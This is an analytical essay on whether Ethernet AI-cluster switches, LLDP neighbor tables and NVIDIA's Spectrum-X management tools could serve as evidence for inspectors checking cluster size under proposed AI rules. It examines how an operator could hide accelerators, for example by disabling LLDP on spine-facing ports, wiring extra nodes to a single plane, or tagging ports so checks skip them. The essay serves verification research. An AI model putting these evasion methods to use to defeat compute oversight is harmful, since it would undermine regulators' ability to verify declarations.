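# Ethernet AI Fabrics and Their Controllers as Witnesses of Cluster Topology

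## How Ethernet AI clusters are wired and what a topology witness would report

An AI cluster is a group of servers that share a fast network and train or run one model together. Many large clusters use Ethernet, the family of standards behind ordinary office networks. Their owners can buy switches from several makers, including NVIDIA, Arista and Cisco, or from firms that build around Broadcom's chips. The switches and their management software keep records of what is plugged into what, which engineers use to find bad cables and cables in the wrong port.

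A regulator, or an inspector under some future treaty on AI, may want to use the same records to check how many machines a cluster contains and whether the number matches the owner's declaration. This would take little extra work, since the switches already hold the records. But whoever runs the cluster usually administers the switches too, and so can edit what the inspector reads.

### Why accelerators have a network of their own

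An accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU). A server commonly holds eight accelerators, joined by short, very fast connections inside the chassis. Training a large model takes many servers. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta pre-trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs for about 54 days. At eight GPUs per server, that is about 2,000 servers.

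In each training step, the accelerators compute their own shares of the work and then exchange results, such as gradients (the corrections to the model's parameters). No accelerator can start the next step until the exchange is over. *Datacenter Ethernet and RDMA* (Hoefler, Roweth and colleagues, 2023) calls this pattern "oblivious bulk synchronous". "Oblivious" means that the traffic depends on settings such as the number of processes and not on the data, so engineers can often work it out before the job starts. One slow link holds up the whole job, and Duan and colleagues cite work in which exchanging gradients took over 90% of the training time. Operators therefore give the accelerators a dedicated network, the backend, separate from the frontend network that carries traffic to customers and the internet. The wiring discussed here is the backend's.

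On Ethernet, backend traffic mostly travels by RoCE, or RDMA over Converged Ethernet. RDMA (remote direct memory access) lets one machine read or write another's memory through the network hardware, without involving the processor at the far end. It came from supercomputing, where it usually ran over InfiniBand, a network that rarely loses packets. RoCE puts InfiniBand's transport protocol inside Ethernet frames, and its second version adds internet addressing so that routers can forward the packets. Ordinary Ethernet drops packets when a switch's buffers fill, and RoCE handles loss badly. In its basic form, the receiver discards everything after a missing packet, and the sender starts again from that packet. To prevent loss, a switch whose buffer is filling signals the device at the other end of the link to pause. The pause stops every flow in its traffic class, including flows bound for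 uncongested places. Even so, by 2023 more RoCE version 2 cards were in use than InfiniBand cards, according to Hoefler and colleagues. An inspector cannot work out the wiring from the addresses in RoCE traffic, because each packet carries the addresses of its two endpoints but no list of the switches between them. That information has to come from the devices at the ends of each cable, or from software that collects it from them.

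### A small fabric

A server connects to the backend through network interface cards, or NICs. A cable runs from each NIC port to a leaf switch, and other cables run from the leaf to spine switches, which only connect leaves to one another. In the basic form of this design, no cable runs directly from a server to a spine or from one leaf to another. The switches and cables together make up the fabric.

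The example used throughout is a small fabric with 2 spines and 4 leaves. Each leaf connects to 8 NIC ports and has one link to each spine, which gives 4 × 8 = 32 server links and 4 × 2 = 8 switch links, 40 in all. Link speeds don't matter for this example. Traffic between two NICs crosses two links if they are on the same leaf and four if they are on different leaves. The four-link paths can go through either spine, so all the NICs can still reach each other if one spine fails.

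The 40 links have 80 ends, of which 40 are on leaves, 8 on spines and 32 on NICs. Each switch link has both ends on switches, while each server link runs from a switch to a NIC inside a server. An inspector who reads only the switches therefore gets two reports of each switch link but only one of each server link, and the server links lead to the accelerators.

Real fabrics repeat the pattern with thousands of ports and often a third tier of switches. Some consist of several parallel planes that share no switches and connect only at the NICs.

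### Four claims about a cluster

A topology witness is a device or controller whose report about links an outside party uses as evidence. A leaf switch can be a witness because it can keep a neighbor record for each port, showing which device and port it receives messages from at the other end. Switches usually learn this through the Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP). A controller, which is software that configures or monitors many switches, can also be a witness because it may collect neighbor records from the whole fabric and combine them into a map.

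Such reports might support four different claims:

1. Presence: this device is here.
2. Adjacency: a cable joins these two ports.
3. Membership: this set of machines forms one cluster.
4. Completeness: nothing else is attached.

These claims need different evidence, and a verifier (the outside party that checks the evidence rather than simply trusting the operator) wants them for different reasons. People conflate them in conversation, and a good map appears to establish all of them at once.

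Checking that chips are present where they should be could help detect smuggling. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described high-end chips as straightforward to smuggle, with no way to know a chip's location or owner once it had left the country. An honest buyer may also want to prove that its chips have not been diverted. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, imagine a data center operator who shows that all the devices bought for a site are networked together there. The usual way to check for a device is to send it a fresh challenge, which it signs with a private key held inside the chip. The main weakness, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), is that anyone who extracts the key can make another chip pass for the original. A valid signature also doesn't show where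 the device is, because the challenge can travel a long way and back. Timing the reply limits how far away the device can be. For a group of chips, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* suggests a computational puzzle that only a large number of machines in one place could solve in the time allowed.

Any map of the cluster is built from adjacencies, such as "port 9 of leaf 1 connects to port 1 of spine 1" in the example. A verifier would care about individual links wherever a rule limits how groups of chips may connect. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* discusses a proposal to restrict the bandwidth between GPUs so that nobody could assemble many consumer chips into a supercomputer. Petrie and colleagues suggest that small users who can show that their devices sit in small clusters, with little bandwidth to the outside, might not have to account in detail for what they run.

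Whether a reporting threshold applies can depend on which machines count as one cluster. The US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) that defined a large computing cluster as machines "transitively connected" by data-center networking of more than 300 Gbit/s, with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training. "Transitively" means that if A connects to B and B to C, all three belong to the same cluster. At the H100's rated 990 trillion operations per second, the threshold comes to about 101,000 chips. Two halls with 60,000 H100s each would fall below it separately, but a connection between them of more than 300 Gbit/s would make them one cluster above it. Owners were to report such clusters by email each quarter, and the proposed text contained no technical check of the wiring.

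The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets a much lower threshold and would place under monitoring any cluster with the capacity of more than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between separate hosts exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if a network joins them to run workloads together. If each NIC port in the example serves one H100, the fabric holds 32, twice the limit. If all 32 are in one building, they count as one cluster however they are wired. If 16 are in one city and 16 in another, neither site exceeds the limit alone, so monitoring depends on whether the link between them makes them one cluster.

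No law or agreement in force in late 2026 appears to require evidence of a cluster's topology. The treaty just described is a draft by researchers, and the reporting rule was a proposal under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Membership follows from adjacency. If each NIC port and each switch counts as a point, the example has 32 + 6 = 38 points, and connecting them takes at least 37 links. The 32 server links and 5 suitably chosen switch links are enough. A verifier who holds genuine records of those 37 links can conclude that the machines form one network, even if the operator withholds the other three. Establishing that two groups of machines are separate is much harder, because the verifier needs assurance that the report omits no link between them, and genuine records of other links cannot provide it.

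Completeness differs from the rest because a report can leave out part of the cluster even when all its records are true. Suppose the operator adds a fifth leaf with 8 more NICs and connects it to both spines, so the fabric now has 50 links and 40 accelerators. If the operator submits the original 40 records and withholds the 10 new ones, the report omits a fifth of the accelerators, though every record in it is true.

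Much of the literature on verifying AI agreements depends on showing that nothing has been left out. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish checking declared uses of computing power from ruling out undeclared ones, which requires accounting for all use of known data centers and establishing that there are no hidden ones. Petrie and colleagues describe how a developer might prove that it did not train a forbidden model by adding up certified records of everything its chips did and showing that the sum equals the data center's total capacity. That proof fails if a leaf switch is missing from the list, because the chips attached to it are not counted. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose network taps that record a fingerprint of all traffic between a data center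 and the outside world. Their design assumes that physical monitoring of the building ensures no cable goes around the tap, so it also depends on a claim that nothing else is attached.

A topology report can be complete only within a given scope, such as one fabric or one building. A cluster's switches hold no trace of a second cluster in another province if no cable connects the two. Cankaya and colleagues treat undeclared computing resources as a separate problem and leave it aside, and anyone who works from fabric records has to do the same.

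### Who attests, and against whom

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has a common vocabulary for this kind of evidence. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes remote attestation as a set of roles. An attester is a device that produces claims about itself as evidence. A verifier checks the evidence against a policy and issues a result. A relying party uses the result to decide, for example, whether to admit a machine to a network. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the attester can produce sound evidence, for example by certifying a key that exists only inside the device.

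In the example fabric, a leaf switch would be an attester, its signed neighbor records would be evidence, and its maker would be the endorser. The inspectorate would usually be both verifier and relying party, which the architecture allows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assigns the roles similarly for AI workloads, with the developer as attester and the regulator as verifier.

The architecture separates the part of a device that collects and signs claims from the part that the claims describe, and it requires that the second part be unable to make the first part sign false claims. This requirement is hard to meet for neighbor records. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a Trusted Platform Module, the security chip found in many computers and switches, collects nothing by itself and depends on another component to supply values. If ordinary switch software supplies the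 neighbor table, the signature is only as trustworthy as that software, which the operator administers.

Topology evidence reverses the usual direction of trust. In the first use case in *RFC 9334*, attestation protects a network operator, which wants trustworthy reports about the machines on its network so that it can keep compromised devices out. The document also notes that owners may treat devices on their own premises as trustworthy and may wish to run their own endorser for them. That arrangement would be worthless for topology evidence, because the operator would be vouching for itself. Cankaya and colleagues instead treat the cluster's operator as the prover and require the evidence to be produced in a way that the prover cannot tamper with.

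The threat model here is the same. The operator can log in to every switch and controller as administrator, replace software where the hardware permits it, move cables, and insert its own equipment between two ports. It also chooses which records to hand over, and it may have a reason to misreport, such as hiding eight accelerators above a limit. It cannot forge a signature without the key, but it may be able to extract a key from protected hardware, because it has the device in its building for years and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* found limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. Even an honest operator has reason to be careful about what it discloses, since a full map of a cluster would be useful to a thief.

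*RFC 9334* covers devices made of several attesters. Its example is a large router in which each slot produces evidence about itself, and a main slot, the lead attester, gathers that evidence and adds its own about the layout of the whole router. A fabric controller would have a role similar to the lead attester's. But the slots of a router normally share a maker, and the NICs, leaves and spines of a fabric may come from three different makers, each with its own keys and its own choice of what to measure.

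How to attest such a mixture is an open problem. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* argues that it would be useful to verify which chips belong to the same cluster, because this would help enforce export controls and because methods for checking a workload typically rely on knowing which chips took part. It asks how remote attestation could work for disaggregated machines, whose components sit in separate boxes on a network, or for devices of different kinds. It suggests Caliptra and OpenTitan, two open designs for the component on which a chip's identity rests, as starting points. Such an identity helps show that a chip is present, but does not by itself establish what is at the other end of a cable. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, describes the existing attestation of processors, GPUs and network chips as a patchwork, and proposes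 extending it to whole data centers, together with tamper-evident cameras and logged access. Aarne thinks much of the technology exists in some form, but that governments cannot mandate it, or agreements refer to it, without precise standards.

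## LLDP: how devices announce themselves to their neighbors

Most of what a switch records about its cables comes from the Link Layer Discovery Protocol, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publishes as standard 802.1AB. Each device sends a short message out of every port at regular intervals that identifies the device and the port, and the device at the other end stores it. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2017), the international edition of the standard, describes the protocol's purpose as filling the databases that network managers use to look up devices and their connections.

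### From frame to table

Ethernet carries messages in frames. Each frame begins with a destination address, a source address and an EtherType, a number that identifies the protocol inside. LLDP's EtherType is 88-CC in hexadecimal. Its usual destination is 01-80-C2-00-00-0E, a group address that stands for the nearest bridge (the standards' word for a switch). Switches normally forward frames toward their destination, but a standards-compliant switch does not forward frames sent to this address, so the message stops at the far end of the cable. Dorr and Steindl's *Proposal for an update of subclause 6.8 Topology discovery*, a 2022 text for industrial networks, requires the address on all ports for this reason.

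The rest of the frame is a series of fields, each with a type, a length and a value of up to 511 bytes. Every message includes a chassis ID that identifies the sending device, a port ID that identifies the sending port, and a time to live, the number of seconds the information remains valid. Optional fields can add a system name, a description, the kind of device, or an address where management software can reach it. Standards bodies and vendors can define their own fields, and a receiver ignores any it does not recognize.

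By default, a port sends a message every 30 seconds, and immediately if the information changes. The time to live is four intervals plus one second, or 121 seconds, so the receiver can miss three messages in a row without losing the record. If the fourth also fails to arrive, the receiver discards the record. Before shutting down a port, a sender can also set the time to live to zero, which makes the neighbor discard the record at once, according to Nokia's documentation. A table therefore covers roughly the last two minutes, so an inspector who wants to know how the cables ran last week needs software that saved a copy.

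When a new message differs in any way from the last one, the receiver replaces the whole old record, according to Bottorff and Congdon's *LLDPv2 Proposal*. LLDP has no way to ask a neighbor for information or confirm that a message arrived, and Nokia notes that administrators can enable sending and receiving separately. If leaf 1 has a record of spine 1, then a message with spine 1's details reached leaf 1, but leaf 1's messages may not have reached spine 1. To check that, one has to read spine 1's table too.

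For the link from its port 9 to port 1 of spine 1, leaf 1 might store this record (the addresses are made up):

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Local port | port 9 | Where the message arrived; leaf 1 adds this itself |
| Chassis ID | 02-00-00-00-01-01 (type: MAC address) | The sending device, spine 1 |
| Port ID | port 1 (type: interface name) | The port that sent the message |
| Time to live | 121 seconds | How long the record stays valid |
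| System name | spine1 | Optional: a name that the administrator chose |
| System capabilities | bridge, router | Optional: the kind of device |
| Management address | 10.0.0.1 | Optional: where management software can reach spine 1 |

A MAC address is the hardware address of a network port, and a device with several MAC addresses may use any of them as its chassis ID. Software on the sending device supplies every value in the record except the local port, and nothing in the frame ties those values to particular hardware. Any machine that can send Ethernet frames can send LLDP frames, and researchers have created false links in experiments by doing so.

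### From tables to a map

Each LLDP record describes one end of one link, so management software has to read many tables to map the network. *Topology Discovery*, an OPC Foundation profile for industrial networks, describes how the software queries a device for data about itself and for its stored records about its neighbors. The profile requires devices that support remote management to announce their management addresses, so the software can also query devices it did not already know about. The software then identifies links by matching each neighbor record with that neighbor's data about itself.

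If the software starts with only the address of leaf 1, it finds both spines in leaf 1's table and the other three leaves in the spines' tables. Leaf 1 records that its port 9 connects to port 1 of spine 1, spine 1 records the same connection from its end, and the software merges the two records into one link. If one record is missing, the software can still draw the link, but only one device's record supports it.

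A search of this kind is good at finding equipment that somebody forgot to list, but an operator can hide equipment from it without forging anything. Both spines would normally have a record of the hidden fifth leaf from the earlier example. If the operator turns off LLDP sending on the two ports of leaf 5 that face the spines, those records disappear from the spines' tables within about two minutes. Each spine then has a port that is up and carrying traffic but has no neighbor on record. An inspector could look for such ports, although the operator also administers the traffic counters.

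### Checking the cables against the plan

Engineers mostly want the map so that they can compare it with the wiring plan. *A High-Performance Design, Implementation, Deployment, and Evaluation of The Slim Fly Network* (2023) describes such a comparison on an InfiniBand cluster. Scripts compared the planned port-to-port links with the output of InfiniBand's discovery command. They found missing links, broken links, and cables in the wrong port, and gave instructions for moving the misplaced cables. Engineers could run the scripts while still plugging cables in. On Ethernet, the LLDP tables can replace the discovery command's output.

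Dorr and Steindl specify that such a check in an industrial network should compare each device's model, manufacturer and management address, and each port's name and what is connected to it. The check ignores serial numbers and MAC addresses because these change when a technician replaces a broken unit, and a repair should not set off an alarm. An inspector who tracks particular machines would want to know about a replacement, but the check passes if an operator swaps a switch for another of the same model and gives it the same settings.

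Cables fail often enough in large AI clusters to be a practical problem. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026), a paper on NVIDIA's Ethernet fabric, describes connecting hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables as perhaps the hardest part of getting a cluster running quickly. Speed matters to owners. xAI's Colossus reached full capacity in four months, compared with one or two years for a conventional large data center. The paper reports that a "non-negligible portion" of the cables malfunction and that operators disable the faulty links. This statement doesn't include a failure rate, and it covers broken cables rather than cables plugged into the wrong port.

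To interpret a mismatch, an inspector would need to know how often cables are plugged into the wrong port by accident, but measured rates appear to be scarce in the research literature. If the rate were one in a thousand, a cluster with 200,000 cables would start with 200 accidental errors, and a deliberate change could look just like one of them.

### How many records the example gives

Each of the 80 link ends in the example can hold one neighbor record. To get all 80 records, every port has to send, every port has to receive, and the manager has to read the tables on the servers as well as those on the switches. The number falls quickly when any of this is missing:

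| Which devices send | Whose tables the manager reads | Records | Links on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches and NICs | Switches and servers | 80 | 40 |
| Switches and NICs | Switches only | 48 | 40 |
| Switches only | Switches and servers | 48 | 40 |
| Switches only | Switches only | 16 | 8 |

When all devices send LLDP messages and only the switches are read, each leaf has 10 records (8 for NICs and 2 for spines) and each spine has 4. These 4 × 10 + 2 × 4 = 48 records give a complete map. If the NICs stop sending, the leaves lose their 32 records of server links. The map still shows the six switches correctly, but it no longer shows any servers or how many accelerators the switches serve.

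The third row also has 48 records, but here the servers hold the 32 for their own links, because they still receive the leaves' messages. An inspector would have to collect those 32 from the servers, where the operator can run any software.

Much depends on whether the NICs send LLDP messages. The OPC Foundation's profile requires end devices to support sending but not receiving, while switches must support both. NICs that followed this rule and had sending turned on would give at least the second row. But the rule applies to industrial equipment, and a device that supports sending may not do it by default.

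A server's LLDP announcements can come from a program in the operating system, such as lldpd on Linux, or from the firmware of the NIC itself. The program stops when the operator installs a system image without it, while firmware can continue whatever the server is running. The two may also identify the sender differently. An operating system can announce all eight NICs of a server under one chassis ID, whereas firmware that has information only about its own card may make them look like eight separate devices. An inspector would therefore have to check the settings for the particular card and system image in use.

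### What the tables cannot show

LLDP misses some components even when every device sends accurate information. Patch panels and optical splitters have no electronics, so they send nothing. If a splitter diverts part of the light in a fiber to a third machine, the neighbor tables at both ends don't change. A device that doesn't run LLDP is also missing from the tables, though the port it connects to may show as active with no neighbor listed.

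Some equipment passes LLDP frames along, which makes the devices on either side of it appear to be adjacent. *Link Layer Discovery Protocol and MIB* (Congdon, 2002), the draft that brought the protocol to the IEEE, already allowed for this. Switches and routers examine each frame and are not supposed to forward LLDP messages, but a repeater copies all signals without examining them, so it forwards LLDP messages too. IEEE slides from 2006 mention "many non-standard devices" in use and suggest that all equipment that forwards frames transparently should at least send its own LLDP messages. Equipment that an operator inserts to deceive would presumably not follow this suggestion.

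A repeater with several machines attached can cause a further problem, because a port then receives messages from more than one neighbor. A table that listed them all would give a useful warning, but the industrial profile requires room for only one neighbor per port. When a table with that minimum is full, it keeps only the latest neighbor to arrive, so a manager who reads it sees a single ordinary neighbor.

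Which device counts as a "neighbor" also depends on the message's destination address. Bottorff and Congdon (2025), in *IEEE Std 802.1AB LLDP for IETF LSVR Neighbor Discovery and Configuration*, propose a group address for the nearest router, so that routers can discover one another for a new routing protocol. A switch between two routers might forward such a message, and the resulting record would correctly identify the routers even though no single cable connects them. A verifier therefore needs to know which address the recorded messages were sent to.

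The reporting switches' tables also omit links that don't touch those switches. The operator might have a second plane of switches whose tables it doesn't hand over, or might run cables directly between servers. A NIC's record doesn't show what sits behind the NIC, so a server with eight accelerators looks the same as one with none unless the software adds its own field.

### History, and the question of authentication

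Congdon's draft of March 2002 took much of its text from an expired draft that Andy Bierman and Keith McCloghrie had written for an IETF working group. The aim was a common way to represent physical connections within one "management domain", so that an administrator could manage equipment from several makers together. The draft's short security section covers only the risk that LLDP reveals which devices and addresses exist in a network, and doesn't address false messages. It suggests restricting access to the database and turning LLDP off on selected ports, which is what hides leaf 5.

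In the next version, from May 2002, Congdon writes that a device might hold back its LLDP messages until the port has passed an access check, but makes this optional. In a note, Congdon also raises the idea of numbering the messages so that receivers could ignore old ones, but is unsure how that would work. Numbering alone would not have stopped forgery, because a forger could write the next number without a key.

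The IEEE published the first edition of the standard in 2005 and revised it in 2009 and 2016. The 2016 edition made corrections but added no new functions. IEEE (2016) lists two amendments to it, both from 2021. According to IEEE slides from 2025, 802.1ABcu added data models in YANG, a language that management software uses to read and configure devices, and 802.1ABdh allowed larger databases.

The second amendment let a port announce more than fits into one frame, usually of 1,500 bytes. Bottorff and Congdon calculated in their proposal that the fields two IEEE committees had defined would take 2,533 bytes if each appeared once at its maximum size. They proposed to keep the first frame as an ordinary LLDP message and add a field listing further frames, which the receiver could then request. This would allow a total of over 100 kilobytes. The list includes a check value computed from each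 frame's contents, so that the receiver can tell whether its copy is current. Anyone can compute the value, so it doesn't authenticate the sender.

Bottorff and Congdon knew that people working on routing at the IETF wanted authentication, but they left it out of the proposal because they thought it needed security experts and its own project. The larger database might still help such a project. A common type of digital signature takes only 64 bytes and would fit in the old frame, but the certificates needed to check it often take a kilobyte or more each.

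The standard's table of contents, as reproduced by the German standards body DIN, has a heading on security considerations, but these concern the database through which managers read LLDP data. The mandatory fields in each message include no signature. A new revision won't change this. Its purpose is to merge the amendments and make corrections, according to the page for IEEE 802.1's *P802.1AB-2016-Revision*. Parsons's (2026) request for approval to send the draft to its final review, in *LMSC Consent Agenda 17 July 2026*, stated that the project was not meant to provide new functionality.

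The omission has begun to worry some users. Schmidt, Bohn and Steindl (2026) wrote to the IEEE in May on behalf of an industrial networking association. In *Request for an Official IEEE 802 Position on Security*, they called LLDP and similar protocols a potential attack surface and asked how the IEEE meant to protect them. The IEEE 802.1 working group replied in July, in *Liaison response to “Request for an Official IEEE 802 Position on Security”* (2026), that it does not intend to secure each protocol separately. It relies on MACsec, which encrypts and authenticates all frames on a link whatever they contain, and expects to protect future protocols of this kind in the same way.

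MACsec is a sensible answer to the association's question of how devices on a network can trust one another's messages. The devices on a link share a secret key, and each can check that a frame came from a holder of that key. But the check leaves no signature that an outsider, such as an inspector, could verify afterward, and the neighbor table is still an ordinary table in the operator's switch.

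## NVIDIA Spectrum-X: one cluster on several separate planes

Spectrum-X is NVIDIA's design for the Ethernet backend of a large AI cluster. It combines Spectrum switches with ConnectX NICs, usually to connect NVIDIA GPUs. In the small fabric used so far, a search of the neighbor tables that starts at any switch can reach every other switch. A Spectrum-X cluster may instead consist of several networks, with no cables between switches in different networks, so a search confined to switches covers only part of the cluster.

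### Four planes behind one NIC

*NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (May 2026) describes a cluster in which each ConnectX-8 NIC splits its 800 Gbps across four 200 Gbps ports. Each port connects to a different plane, which has its own leaves and spines. Traffic can't cross between planes inside the network, so the NIC has to choose a plane for each packet before sending it.

The main reason for this design is that it lets a two-tier network connect more NICs. A switch chip has a fixed total capacity, which its maker can divide into a few fast ports or many slower ones. In a standard two-tier network of switches with k ports, each leaf connects to k/2 NICs and uses its other ports for spines. Each spine can connect to k leaves, so the network can hold at most k²/2 NICs. The paper gives a two-tier maximum of 128K, which matches 512 ports per switch (512²/2 = 131,072). If the same chips had 128 ports of 800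 Gbps, the limit would be 8,192, and anything larger would need a third tier. The paper's three-tier maximum is 16 million. The usual formula, k³/4, gives about twice that for 512 ports, so NVIDIA must be assuming a more restrictive third tier, which the paper doesn't explain.

With four planes, each NIC has four links to the leaves. To reduce the number of cables, NVIDIA uses shuffle boxes, passive optical boxes that regroup the fibers of incoming cables so that one cable from a server can serve several planes. Like a patch panel, a shuffle box doesn't appear in the LLDP tables, which still list the correct devices at both ends. The box is more of a problem for an inspector on foot, who can follow a cable from a server to the box but can't see from outside where each fiber goes next.

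According to the paper, Spectrum-X runs in tens of customer clusters with over a million GPUs in total. It is unclear how many of these clusters have several planes, because the figure covers the whole product line, which began with the H100 generation. Two of the paper's three test clusters have a single plane. The third has four planes and 1,152 GPUs, and the results for 256,000 GPUs come from simulation. In one version of the multiplane design, the NIC hardware balances traffic across the planes. NVIDIA's *Hardware Multiplane Spectrum-X Quick Start (Tech Preview)*, a setup guide for clusters that run Kubernetes, a common system for managing programs across servers, recommends this version only for evaluation, which suggests that part of the design was still new in 2026. NVIDIA's *Software Multiplane Spectrum-X Quick Start* describes an alternative in which software does the balancing.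 The wiring raises the same difficulty for an inspector in both versions.

### Half of an 80-link cluster

Suppose that each of the 32 NICs in the example has two ports instead of one, and that the operator builds a second copy of the fabric for the second ports. Each plane has 32 server links and 8 switch links, so the cluster now has 12 switches and 80 links. An inspector who reads only the switches of plane A finds 6 switches and 40 links. Their tables may contain no sign of plane B, because every neighbor listed is either another switch in plane A or a NIC port that faces plane A. To find plane B, the inspector has to go through a server and read what the other port of a NIC receives. The mapping software must also recognize the two ports as parts of one NIC. Otherwise it will draw two unconnected networks with 32 endpoints each.

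The map of one plane is still useful, because every NIC normally connects to every plane. If the records are genuine, plane A's 40 links are enough to establish that all 32 NICs belong to one network. But the map understates the bandwidth between them. A four-plane NIC has 800 Gbit/s, while the map of any one plane shows only 200 Gbit/s ports. This difference could matter under a rule like the 2024 US proposal, which has a threshold of 300 Gbit/s.

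An operator could hide accelerators from plane A's map by attaching them only to plane B. Adding a fifth leaf to plane B, with 8 more NICs and a link to each of the plane's two spines, brings the cluster to 90 links and 40 accelerators. Plane A's map still has the same 40 links, and it is accurate and complete for plane A. Plane A also has no active ports without a recorded neighbor, whereas the spines had two in the single-plane version.

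The hidden accelerators would have half the usual bandwidth, but the system might well tolerate them because of how Spectrum-X handles failures. For each destination, the sending NIC keeps a separate congestion record for each plane and sends probes over each. After several probes in a row go unanswered, it stops using that plane for that destination. A NIC that never had a cable to plane A may look much like one whose cable has failed, although NVIDIA's experiments didn't include this case. When the researchers cut one of a NIC's four links, traffic moved to the other three in under 3 milliseconds, compared with 1.08 seconds for a software balancer, and reached 75% of full speed. In a training run on 64 servers, brief failures of this kind slowed the steps by less than 5%. An inspector therefore can't count on a missing plane link to make a job fail.

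The NIC's congestion records are interesting because they cover all the planes at once, but they show only whether a destination answers on a plane, not which cables lead to it. They also change constantly, and the paper describes no way to export or sign them. BGP, a routing protocol, handles lasting failures inside a plane. It tracks changes in the topology so that switches can send less traffic toward places with reduced capacity.

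Another clue is traffic, which Spectrum-X switches and NICs can measure and report at intervals of 100 microseconds to 10 milliseconds. Because the hardware spreads packets evenly, NVIDIA's engineers expect equivalent ports to carry nearly equal loads, and they treat a port that differs from the rest as a likely fault. They also compare whole planes this way. If 8 extra accelerators were using only plane B, it would tend to carry more traffic than plane A, though the other NICs would shift some of their traffic to plane A and make the difference harder to see. The operator also administers the traffic counters.

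### Which software draws the whole map

NVIDIA's switches commonly run the company's own operating system, Cumulus Linux. LLDP is on by default, according to NVIDIA's *Link Layer Discovery Protocol*, and an administrator can turn it off for the whole switch or for one port. NVIDIA's *Prescriptive Topology Manager* describes a Cumulus program that runs on the switch and checks its cables by comparing its LLDP neighbors with a wiring plan whenever a link goes up or down. Each switch does this separately, so the program doesn't produce a map of the network.

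The map comes from NetQ, which NVIDIA's *NetQ Topology Provider* describes as the standard management software for Spectrum-X. According to NVIDIA's user guide, software agents on the switches and servers send their data to a central server. NetQ keeps a history, so an inspector could look further back than the roughly two minutes that an LLDP table covers. However, the timestamps come from the reporting device's clock, which the operator can set.

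NVIDIA's *Network Topology* describes a NetQ view that covers "all monitored nodes" and lists the device and port at both ends of each link. A user can also display one plane at a time. NetQ can therefore map a cluster across its planes, but only if the operator has installed agents in all of them. A plane without agents on its switches would be missing from the view, or would appear only through what the servers' agents report. The map can also include switches that are virtual machines. The details panel identifies these in the field for the switch's chip, which is worth checking during an inspection.

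NetQ also has a test, described in NVIDIA's *Validation Tests Reference*, that compares the topology derived from LLDP with a blueprint the user provides. If the blueprint includes the hidden leaf, the test doesn't flag it, so the inspector would need to bring a blueprint based on the owner's declaration.

NVIDIA has a separate Cable Validation Tool for detailed work on cables, which users can start from NetQ. According to NVIDIA's introduction to the tool, its agents check each link every 10 seconds and report any change, or send a routine report every 10 minutes. NVIDIA's *Installation Notes* specify that the tool needs the LLDP program lldpd on Ethernet servers. The planned wiring comes from a workbook described in NVIDIA's *P2P File*. The workbook has columns for each link's plane and shuffle box, and a separate sheet for the passive cable segments in between. Nothing in a shuffle box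 can report to the tool, so the sheet is only the operator's description of the path.

The tool has one check that might reveal an optical splitter, which the neighbor tables don't show. It raises an alarm if the light received on a link is more than 3 decibels weaker than the light sent. A splitter that diverts half the light causes a loss of about 3 decibels, which is at the threshold. One that diverts a tenth causes a loss of only about half a decibel and would probably go unnoticed.

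NVIDIA's Config Manager has another cable check, which compares the switches with the owner's inventory database. It also works on Arista, Juniper and Cisco switches. If LLDP fails to identify a neighbor, the check looks for the expected hardware address in the switch's address tables. A link passes if any one of its identity checks succeeds. Administrators can tag a port so that the software checks only whether the link is up. NVIDIA's *Cable Validation* warns that this "does not prove that it reaches the intended host or port" and asks them to remove the tag before final acceptance. Another tag makes the software ignore a port. The report lists only problems, so it may be short because the cabling is good or because many ports are tagged.

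| Software | What it reads | Coverage | What it compares with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive Topology Manager | One switch's LLDP neighbors | One switch | A planning file |
| NetQ | Data from agents on switches and servers | All monitored devices, in any plane | A blueprint from the user |
| Cable Validation Tool | Data from agents on switches and servers | All planes in the workbook | The workbook |
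| Config Manager | LLDP and address tables of each switch | The chosen switches at a site | The inventory database |

These tools can give different results for the same deception. Suppose the operator leaves the fifth leaf out of every plan and turns off LLDP on its two spine-facing ports. If the Cable Validation Tool has agents on the spines, it should report either an extra cable or an unknown neighbor, since both ports are up. Only users with administrator rights can see "unknown neighbor" findings, so an inspector would need a privileged account. Config Manager should report nothing, because the ports have no planned connection for it to check and it reports an unplanned connection only when LLDP reveals a neighbor.

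NVIDIA's guides to these tools describe web pages, spreadsheets and programming interfaces, but no signed output. To fetch the map from NetQ, a program logs in with a username and password, and what it receives depends on which sites that account can access. The operator controls the accounts and the server. An inspector who saves a copy has no signature to show a third party that the data came from particular switches or that nobody changed it on the way.

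NVIDIA will end service for NetQ on November 21, 2029, and is replacing it with Minerva. Minerva's features don't match NetQ's one to one, and owners can't migrate a NetQ installation directly. An inspection procedure written around NetQ's map would need revision within about three years.

### NET01: the switches above a server

A tenant, meaning a customer who rents part of a cluster, usually has no access to the switches or to NetQ. NVIDIA is itself a tenant, because it obtains GPU capacity from cloud companies. Its requirements for these companies reached version 2.4 in September (NVIDIA, 2026). Under the topology requirement, NET01, the provider's programming interface must report the backend switches between each server and the core of the network, and each switch must have a unique and stable identifier.

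The purpose, according to NVIDIA's *Network Transport and Fabric Visibility*, is to place jobs well. A scheduler tries to keep a job's servers under the same leaf, where paths are shortest. The scheduler doesn't need to know the wiring for this, and NET01 doesn't require it to be reported. The text allows a reported "switch" to be either a physical switch or "a logical connectivity domain", meaning a group of equipment that the provider treats as one unit.

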